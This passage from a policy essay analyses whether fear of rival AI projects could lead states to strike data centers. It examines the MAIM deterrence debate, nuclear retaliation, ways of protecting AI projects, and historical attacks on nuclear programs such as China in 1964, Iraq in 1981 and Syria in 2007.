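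Fearon adds that a threatened state could change how it delivers its weapons. It could hide them on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country, and he mentions a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes where enemy navies could not follow. Such measures would be expensive and dangerous, but they mean the attacker has to defeat the arsenal its rival will have after reacting, rather than the one the rival has today.

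Goldstein and Salib give more weight to the chance that AGI would weaken deterrence. They consider an AGI that disables another country's nuclear arsenal, perhaps by finding its submarines or breaking into the systems that transmit launch orders. The country with the AGI could then threaten nuclear attack without fear of retaliation and dictate terms to everyone else. They are unsure whether this is possible, partly because nuclear weapons are simple machines that can work with 1950s technology and are not connected to networks that an AI could hack.

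Their argument does not depend on the AGI succeeding, however. A government that merely expected to lose its deterrent might build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically after an attack, or let more people order a launch. These steps would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. A strike on data centers would then be more dangerous, even though the rival had become weaker in a technical sense.

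Winter-Levy and Fearon have the stronger case if AI progresses gradually, because the hiding side has cheap countermeasures and the attacker needs near-perfect results. Their case is weaker if AI improves within weeks or months. Winter-Levy says the outcome would depend on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt, and that a slow response could leave them dangerously vulnerable for a time. Better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects would be especially hard for its rival to notice, since the rival would see no new sensors or missile defenses.

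### Attacking while retaliation is still possible

A state that expects a rival's AI to expose its own submarines and mobile missiles may want to bomb the rival's data centers while its nuclear forces can still deter an overwhelming response. Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first".

The rival's own arsenal might be completely secure, so the threatened state would be gambling that the rival also preferred a limited conflict to a nuclear one.

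The threatened state would usually have safer options than a preventive strike. It could build more missiles, move them more often, add decoys or put warheads on missiles it normally keeps unarmed. Fearon thinks past nuclear competition shows that states tend to respond to better counterforce with such measures. New submarines take years to build, but crews can spread netting over a road in days. A strike becomes tempting if leaders believe that none of these measures would work in time, or that a superintelligence would find a way around all of them.

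A leader who feared a rival's AI model would have to bomb the rival's data centers before training finished, because a later attack might only give the rival a reason to use the model. A leader who waits for proof that his nuclear deterrent is in danger may therefore act too late for bombing to help.

### The United States and China

The American debate in the 1960s over attacking China's nuclear program began before China had a bomb. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) now estimates that China has about 620 warheads, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate the American military stockpile at roughly 3,700 warheads, which is about six times as many.

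China publishes no official figures on its nuclear stockpile, so all estimates of its size are uncertain. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and that production had slowed. Schneider (2026) is skeptical of this report in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* because earlier Pentagon reports underestimated China's growth. The Pentagon has also forecast that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world*.

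Much of the expansion consists of missile silos. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new ones by January 2025, and a year later China had loaded hundreds of missiles into its three large northern fields. If Lieber and Press's 90% figure applied to these silos, an attacker using three warheads on each would need 1,050 warheads and would have about a 70% chance of destroying all 350. The United States has more than 1,700 deployed warheads, enough to attempt such an attack, but it would also have to find China's mobile missiles and submarines, and China might launch before the warheads arrived.

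China's submarines add less protection than one might expect from their number. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) judged that the submarines were patrolling continuously with nuclear weapons but could not hit the continental United States from where they operated. They are easier to protect near the Chinese coast, but to threaten the American mainland they would have to move into waters where the US Navy would have a better chance of finding them.

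China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links to a strategy of surviving an attack and then retaliating. This makes a hasty launch less likely, but it could leave China badly exposed to a surprise attack if the United States found the storage sites. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* reports SIPRI's 2026 assessment that China may now occasionally mount a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. If fear of American AI led China to keep many more missiles ready, a surprise attack would be less likely to disarm it, but early nuclear use would be more likely.

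An American leader considering a strike on Chinese data centers might believe that China's arsenal was vulnerable, especially if he favored damage limitation. Even an attack that destroyed 95% of China's 620 warheads would leave 31. Some of those would be on missiles that could not reach the United States, and defenses might stop a few others, but he would still be risking several American cities to delay an AI project. His belief that the arsenal was vulnerable could plausibly affect his decision if he already thought the project threatened national survival. If he thought the threat was smaller, he would probably rely on Chinese restraint instead, and the arsenal's vulnerability would have little to do with his choice.

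Chinese leaders considering a strike on American data centers could not realistically hope to disarm the United States, so they would strike only if they believed Washington would limit its response or feared American AI enough to risk a larger war. A more secure Chinese nuclear arsenal would ease that fear and make an American attack more dangerous for the United States, but it might also make Chinese leaders more confident that a limited strike of their own would not escalate.

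## Whether the power to disable each other's AI projects deters or provokes

A government that attacks a rival's data centers risks losing its own in return, a loss with probability m and harm M in the earlier strike rule. Hendrycks and colleagues think this shared exposure could keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they proposed in March 2025, the major powers remain able to wreck each other's AI projects and warn that they will do so if anyone tries to gain dominance. Critics at RAND and elsewhere think such warnings could make attacks more likely.

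### What MAIM asks of governments

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government threatened by a rival's superintelligence would act before seeing what the rival did with it, starting with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage of training runs. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers or their power supply. A government that expects this response should be less willing to start a project that would provoke it.

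The proposal is partly a prediction and partly advice. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticize the original paper for blurring the two, and a defender of the proposal conceded in a comment on their article that the paper could have been clearer. According to the commenter, the prediction is that states will exploit the vulnerability of today's AI projects, and the advice is to keep projects vulnerable even if new technology would let a state protect its own.

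Hendrycks later answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. The paper lists several measures that would make MAIM more stable. Governments should work out a ladder of responses, tie their threats to concrete national security interests and keep discussing which projects they will not tolerate. They should also let each other verify what their data centers are doing and avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could take as a drastic escalation.

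Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS breaks the prediction into three claims. He considers it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working as predicted. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

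Delaney's second estimate covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons, so it is not a forecast of air strikes in particular. He thinks the harsher options are much less likely. He also notes that China has less reason to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the second and third claims are not really independent.

### Stopping a project before it finishes

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping an AI project before anyone can use the result. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. They call it preemption, though most such attacks on AI projects would be preventive.

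Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who fired. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that MAIM lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and that it may lack the other three as well.

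Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state sabotaging an AI project because it fears the result does not need forces that can survive an earlier attack. They add that the state does not need to reveal itself either, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer even if the developer would never learn who was responsible.

Their reply is persuasive about stopping projects, but it doesn't explain what would deter the sabotage itself. For a truly deniable attack, m is close to zero. Anonymity also conflicts with the ladder of responses. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but a developer whose training run mysteriously fails may blame its own engineers.

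In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The superpowers kept the peace because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation. Under MAIM, each side would be preparing to strike first at the other's AI industry, which he thinks would be deeply destabilizing.

### When only one side has this power

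In the earlier example, a strike was worth 18 before the leader considered retaliation, so he could accept a 1.8% chance of nuclear retaliation, which he would count as a loss of 1,000. Now suppose he also sees a 50% chance of losing his own AI program (m = 0.5) and values it at 20 (M = 20). This adds an expected loss of 10, so the strike is worth 8, and he can accept only a 0.8% chance of nuclear retaliation.

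With a milder reprisal that would cause a loss of 30, the highest acceptable chance falls from 60% to about 27%. A leader who becomes convinced that his rival can no longer disable his program will accept the higher chances again, as the claim under examination predicts.

MAIM's mutual threat does least to restrain the governments with the most reason to attack. It has only a small effect on a leader who is very frightened of his rival's AI. If he thinks the strike would avert a harm of 400, the threat to his own program lowers the highest chance of nuclear retaliation he would accept only from 19.8% to 18.8%. The threat also does little to deter a leader who has no serious AI program to lose.

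The 50% must also be risk that the strike adds. Suppose the leader already sees a 30% chance that his rival will sabotage his program even if he doesn't strike. Striking then adds only 20 points, and he can accept a 1.4% chance of nuclear retaliation. If the rival is equally likely to sabotage the program whether or not the leader strikes, the threat of sabotage does not deter the leader at all. This is a problem for MAIM because its threat applies to dangerous projects whether or not their owners have attacked anyone.

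A leader who believes his program is safe from sabotage can also race without fear. If he is already ahead, he may see no need to bomb his rival, unless the rival is about to break a monopoly he wants to keep. If only one government can sabotage the other's program, sabotage could also become more common and open strikes rarer, because that government has little reason to send missiles when it can quietly ruin its rival's training runs.

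The weaker side may become more dangerous too. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Delaney likewise thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since Russia can't otherwise compete. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a mild form of attack because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

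Better security at American laboratories could therefore remove the options that a frightened rival would try before war. This concern is reasonable, but it applies only if the rival fears American AI more than it fears war with the United States. A Russian government that could no longer steal American models would still have strong reasons to accept the disadvantage.

### Red lines and the difficulty of seeing them

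Wildeford and Delaney worry about salami slicing, in which a state moves toward a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. An American company can buy more chips and automate a little more of its research every month without doing anything as clear-cut as launching a missile.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion does stand out. They use the term for AI research and development that runs without human involvement, as opposed to AI that assists human researchers. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves.

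Even this line would be hard to locate. A company might let AI do half of its research, then nearly all of it, while people continued to approve the results. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell a fully automated laboratory from one where a few people still made important decisions, because the same chips would be running in the same buildings.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Delaney's review gives a similar example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that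 NATO would never fire.

Vague threats can work in these cases because a state can easily avoid the forbidden act. No government routinely needs to black out a foreign grid or fly into NATO airspace. AI companies, however, constantly add computing power for commercial reasons. A vague warning gives them little idea of when to stop, and a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to assume that it is still well below the limit.

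The line also has to leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that deterrence depends on a level of AI progress that rivals could detect and interrupt before smarter systems followed. Abecassis warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If it proved too fast, they say, governments could choose an earlier line with a wider safety margin. But an earlier line would probably catch many ordinary projects, and their owners would have good reason to see an attack as unprovoked.

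Governments would also have trouble judging how close a rival was to crossing any line. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide its data centers or spread the work across several sites. Delaney's review adds that spying on current developments is far easier than predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology. A government might steal a laboratory's test results and still not know whether the model would upset the military balance.

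Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, fear that under MAIM each side would watch the other with near paranoia and misread what it saw. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that it is dangerous for governments to know too little about each other's projects, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would fear each other's projects even without MAIM, and that its inspections and talks would give them better information.

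They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a declared policy of sabotage could make it worse. Each side has to break into the other's networks in advance to be able to carry out its threats, and a state that discovers the intrusion cannot know whether the intruder is gathering information or about to attack. The inspections would help, but suspicious rivals would have to agree to them first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI the main danger and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security.

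### Whether the threat would stop a determined developer

MAIM can fail even if everyone understands and believes the threat. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state might as well keep going and hope its project survives.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and that rivals have a 90% chance of stopping its project. The expected value of continuing is then 10, before subtracting the project's costs. If giving up is worth nothing, even a 90% chance of failure may not deter the state.

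Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state would not have to give up AI altogether. The threats would focus on especially risky methods, such as recursion, and the state could continue with safer ones. If a forbidden project is worth 100 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and slower progress that rivals tolerate is worth 30, the state should hold back unless it sees more than a 30% chance of success. If it races anyway, it has to divert money and effort from research to protection.

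With this reply, MAIM can deter a rational developer, but only if rivals leave tolerated projects alone. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. To hold back, a state would need to trust its rivals not to demand more later. That is hard for rivals to promise, for the same reasons that a rising state cannot promise future restraint.

The threat also has to be effective. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think less would be enough, because most laboratories have remarkably poor security and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney's review mentions the possibility that China could claim to have tampered with an American model. Even if the claim were false, it might keep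 the United States from trusting the model with military work.

These methods could slow a rival without destroying most of its data centers. But MAIM is supposed to hold until governments agree on something more stable, which could take years, so a state would have to keep interrupting its rival. Mazarr adds that if a state reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could use that superintelligence to block the attack. Leaders who believed this might respond to MAIM's threats by speeding up to get past the dangerous period.

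### The risk of escalation

In 2018, the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite this to show that the United States might deter the attacks that MAIM depends on. Chinese leaders considering sabotaging an American AI project could decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

American leaders could also mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff. Delaney observes in a review that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. If the United States ignored such a warning about AI, and China then acted on it, both governments would be in a crisis neither had planned.

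In response, Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states escalate gradually. A state that starts with minor interference shows that it is serious and gives its rival time to reconsider before anyone fires a missile. Delaney thinks China would probably start this way.

Gradual escalation also gives the victim time to prepare. After a first cyberattack, a developer will search its networks for other intruders, copy its models to more places and guard its buildings more closely. If these precautions cut a later strike's chance of success from 50% to 30%, the strike's value falls from 18 to 10, before counting retaliation. A government that expects to need missiles eventually may therefore skip the milder steps. Gradual escalation is most likely to prevent open attacks when sabotage alone has a good chance of being enough.

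Each side might also see itself as the defender. Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect international norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. For now, most governments regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. As long as they do, the victim of a strike is likely to feel justified in retaliating.

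### Exposed or protected data centers

MAIM needs AI projects to stay exposed. According to Delaney's review, a government that favored MAIM might build data centers far from cities and from critical military or civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. This is the opposite of placing them near civilians to make retaliation more credible. The government might also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what it was doing.

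A government that preferred to race would protect its data centers, invest in distributed training and threaten severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy that would also make it hard for rivals to judge American progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks agreed red lines and escalation steps.

Frelinger and Mueller recommend protection for a different reason. With their AGI Rideout strategy, they want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, a state whose forces can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire at the first warning. For AI, they propose making the whole industry more resilient and preparing defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

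In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects: protecting the projects so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and offering the potential attacker a better alternative. Protection also works against covert attacks, because the owner does not need to know who is responsible. Mazarr also favors dispersing, concealing and hardening parts of the AI industry, and would combine resilience with mutual promises of restraint.

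The table compares these positions using the strike rule. The harm averted stays at 40 and the harm from nuclear retaliation stays at 1,000. Protection is assumed to cut the chance that a strike works from 50% to 10%.

| Who can disable the other's AI program | Chance the strike works | Chance the attacker loses its own program | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
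| Both sides | 50% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Only the attacker | 50% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Neither side | 10% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Only the rival | 10% | 50% | None, since the strike never pays |

With these numbers, mutual protection discourages strikes more than mutual exposure does, because a strike that will probably fail is unattractive even to a leader whose own program is safe. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that fear of the rival's AI cannot be the same in every row, since every government has more to fear from a bid for dominance that nobody can interrupt. In the "neither side" row, a strike becomes as attractive as under mutual exposure once the harm it would avert rises from 40 to 100.

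The choice between MAIM and AGI Rideout therefore depends heavily on how suddenly AI changes the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, which would give a resilient country time to respond to each new threat. Frelinger and Mueller's defenses against AI-enabled weapons would reduce the danger further. If Mazarr is right, resilience looks better than a standing threat of sabotage. But if AI could give one state overwhelming power within months, protecting every project would also protect the most dangerous one, and MAIM's supporters would have the better argument.

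### The danger while protection is under construction

Defenses should discourage an attack once they are complete, but a rival may strike before then. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that his rival's project is dangerous, and he will know for certain in a year. If the project is dangerous, a successful strike would avert a harm of 40. Any strike would bring him a direct loss of 2 and an expected loss of 5 from retaliation. A strike now has a 50% chance of success but may hit a harmless project, while waiting would let him strike only if the project proves dangerous.

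| What happens over the next year | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centers stay exposed, with a 50% chance that a later strike works | 3 | 6.5 | Wait |
| Some protection, with a 35% chance | 3 | 3.5 | Wait |
| Strong protection, with a 20% chance | 3 | 0.5 | Strike now |
| Strong protection, and retaliation costs 10 instead of 5 | −2 | 0 | Do not strike |

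In this example, strong protection provokes a strike that the leader would otherwise have put off, and half the time there would have been no danger. If the same protection had already been in place, striking immediately would have been worth −3. The risk of a strike comes from the change in protection, and it is greatest when the rival can see that its opportunity is about to disappear.

The last row shows how fear of retaliation can protect a construction site. A country can strengthen its data centers with less risk if both it and its rival are confident in its nuclear deterrent. It is in more danger during construction if it looks unable to retaliate, so here too the attacker's belief about retaliation can decide the outcome.

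Rivals may also see a state's efforts to protect its AI projects as evidence of bad intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardened its projects while ignoring demands for transparency and earlier acts of sabotage, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" that it was belligerent. This overstates the case, because a state under sabotage would want to protect itself whatever its plans, and the Iranian attacks in the Gulf have given data center owners an ordinary reason to worry about drones.

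If a government built an underground data center to protect its AI project, a rival could watch the construction by satellite for years. Storing copies of a model in several secure places is much faster and nearly invisible, so it gives a rival little warning that its opportunity to strike is closing. But secret backups do not deter anyone, because an attacker who doesn't know about them still expects the strike to work. A government could make the copies secretly and announce them afterwards, without saying where they were.

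Two rivals could also protect their data centers against attack at about the same pace, so that neither was for long the only one able to disable the other's program. This would be difficult for the United States and China, because the United States has much more AI computing capacity and private companies own most of it. Each government would also have to judge how well the other's defenses worked, which the owners of protected sites have good reasons to keep secret.

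## What attacks on nuclear programs show

As far as outsiders know, no state has yet used force to stop a rival's AI project. But states have attacked nuclear programs, and have planned other attacks that they called off. Their leaders feared a weapon that did not exist yet, and had to guess how the other side would respond if they destroyed the plant that would produce it.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars. British commandos and Allied aircraft targeted a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s. In 1993, the United States struck an Iraqi enrichment plant with missiles to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Before 2025,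 only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were surprise attacks in relative peacetime.

### What the statistics say about retaliation

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled data on the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their related article, *Attacking the Atom*, defines an attack as state-sanctioned force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program, intended to delay the bomb. Because this definition depends on the attacker's purpose as well as the target, a similar one for AI would leave out Iran's wartime attacks on Amazon's data centers.

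Serious consideration is harder to define and detect. In Fuhrmann's survey it ranges from Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approving a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, which India called off at the last minute, to Soviet officials asking Washington for help in attacking a South African plant. The number of known cases also depends on which archives are open. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1988 that the White House had only talked about attacking China's nuclear program. Records declassified later showed that Bundy had passed the president's instructions to the CIA and that the Pentagon had drawn up plans. Researchers may miss cases in which a more secretive government came just as close to attacking.

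Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when the two had a history of violent conflict or divergent foreign policy interests, or when the target was highly autocratic. They found little sign that expected retaliation held states back. In an earlier working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they see another country's bomb as a significant threat.

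According to FORRT's atlas of replication attempts, other researchers re-ran the original data and code for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They obtained the same estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845, which is nearly three times its standard error. This confirms the calculations, but it does not show that the study's measures were right or that its cases were classified correctly.

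The result is the best statistical evidence against the claim that perceived vulnerability invites attack, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it appears. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so no attacker had to fear nuclear retaliation from the target itself. A statistical study also has to estimate how much retaliation a leader expected from something measurable, such as relative military strength, and that estimate may be far from what the leader believed.

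States that threaten their rivals also tend to be better able to retaliate, which can hide the deterrent effect of retaliation. Suppose 25 states with nuclear programs could retaliate severely and 25 could not, and that 20 of the strong states and five of the weak ones frighten their rivals. The rivals attack 15% of the frightening strong states, 40% of the frightening weak ones, and no others. They would attack three strong states and only two weak ones, even though fear of retaliation cut the risk of attack by more than half among states that posed a comparable threat. Fuhrmann and Kreps accounted for several sources of threat, but if their measures missed part of the threat, some of this distortion would remain.

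Fear of retaliation may also matter mainly at the last step, when a government decides whether to carry out a raid it has planned. A government that drops the plan at that point still counts as having seriously considered an attack. This seems to have happened in the United States. According to Fuhrmann's later survey, it held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military costs were too high.

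### Eight decisions

Individual cases show more about what leaders expected. Syria appears twice in the table because the United States and Israel both considered attacking the same reactor and made different decisions.

| Potential attacker and target | Perceived threat | Expected success | Expected retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | High, but the bomb seemed years away | Low, since most sites were unknown | Invasion of Western Europe | No attack |
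| United States and China, 1963–64 | Very high for Kennedy, lower for Johnson | A delay of four or five years at best | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases, perhaps a wider war | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Extreme | High, with one main reactor | Probably limited, since Iraq was fighting Iran | Attack |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | High | High for the known site | A war that would devastate South Korea | No attack |
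| United States and Syria, 2007 | Moderate | Very high | Mostly political | No attack |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | High | Very high | Possibly war, but less likely if Israel kept quiet | Attack |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | High, especially for Israel | Partial, with several sites | Missile attacks, but from a weakened Iran | Attack |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2026 | High, and no longer only nuclear | Unclear | Unclear, though Iran's response in 2025 had been limited | Attack |

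The entries for Iran are the least certain because the main evidence about what leaders expected in 2025 and 2026 is their public statements and the timing of the attacks. Details of the Kennedy administration's deliberations took more than thirty years to become public.

### Retaliation without nuclear weapons

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of a nuclear response. But American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in a war. A military committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon concluded in May 1949 that even an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would neither force a surrender nor seriously slow the Soviet advance in Europe. American intelligence also knew little about where Soviet nuclear sites were and thought a Soviet bomb unlikely before the early 1950s.

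Low urgency, poor odds and the prospect of severe retaliation were all reasons not to attack, so we cannot tell which mattered most. The case is still the only nuclear test of Burdette and Demelash's judgment about wars to preserve a monopoly. Fuhrmann notes that some in the American elite called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The Soviet ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons evidently did not end support for an attack, but Presidents Truman and Eisenhower did not order one.

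The effect of retaliation is easier to see in North Korea. In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found irregularities at North Korean plants, and the government announced it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defense secretary during the 1994 crisis, later said the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program. The main facilities were together at Yongbyon, within easy reach of American aircraft.

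North Korean artillery, however, could shell Seoul. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reported that American commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The United States settled for a diplomatic deal, the Agreed Framework. This fits the claim, since a frightened government with a reachable target held back when it expected terrible retaliation. But the deal also offered a way to freeze the program without a war, and nobody knows what the United States would have done if talks had failed.

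India's plans to attack Kahuta in the 1980s are closer to the mutual vulnerability that MAIM relies on. During the 1984 crisis, Pakistani officials considered attacking nuclear installations in India, so each country's program was at some risk from the other. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have led to war. But one reason he gives for India's restraint is fear of international condemnation, so it is hard to attribute that restraint to the threat to India's own nuclear sites.

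### China in 1963 and 1964

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to reconstruct the American debate over whether to attack China's nuclear program. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable and mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the few known facilities. China had no nuclear weapons yet and no means of striking American cities, and its alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down.

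The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, nevertheless warned in April 1963 that acting alone carried a strong prospect of retaliation and escalation. They thought China might quickly give in to air strikes, instead of escalating, if the Soviets cooperated. Their advice bears directly on the claim because a Chinese bomb would have been equally dangerous with or without Soviet cooperation, which mainly affected how China would respond.

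Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the matter in Moscow in July 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador in May 1963 and September 1964, also without success. Burr and Richelson judge that the Soviet refusal effectively settled the argument over direct action. But fear of retaliation was only part of the reason Washington wanted Soviet support, which would also have made an attack easier to defend to the rest of the world.

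Officials also doubted that an attack would work. The Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing in December 1963, but it required so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the planes before 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou.

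Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in April 1964 that an attack on China's nuclear facilities would delay its program by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would then probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defenses. He added that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.

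The intelligence was even worse than he realized. Analysts assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium. An enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule, had produced its first satisfactory material by mid-January 1964. A raid that destroyed only Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant standing, and American leaders might have believed for months that they had stopped the program.

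The perceived threat also shrank. In an earlier study, Robert Johnson had argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike the United States. Robert Komer, an official on the National Security Council staff, saw at once that this gave Washington less incentive to attack, so China's vulnerability was a reason for restraint. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China, but his critique did not change the policy.

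On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites. They left open the possibility of bombing the sites if fighting broke out for other reasons. Johnson was running for election as the candidate of peace and did not want a war with China over Vietnam. Fear of retaliation was one of several reasons for his decision, and Rachel Whitlark, who has compared Johnson with John F. Kennedy, puts more weight on what each president already believed about nuclear proliferation.

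China exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964. Burr and Richelson find that American forecasts of a cautious nuclear China proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Leaders who expect an AI breakthrough to be catastrophic could be making a similar mistake, although China's few early bombs are weak evidence of what superintelligence might do.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and its nuclear program depended heavily on that reactor. Iraq was also at war with Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980, so it was in a poor position to start another war.

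The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Libya hoped to respond by bombing Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed by a wide margin.

Syria allows a better comparison. In 2007, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush wrote in his memoir that the US Air Force could destroy it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or justification would create "severe blowback". His intelligence agencies were also much more confident that the building was a reactor than that Syria had a weapons program. Israel carried out the strike itself that September.

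Israel was more willing to attack than the United States, and the threat from a Syrian bomb explains this better than exposure to retaliation does. A Syrian bomb would have endangered Israel first. Israel was also far more exposed to retaliation, because Syrian missiles could reach its cities. If that exposure had been decisive, the United States should have been more willing to attack than Israel.

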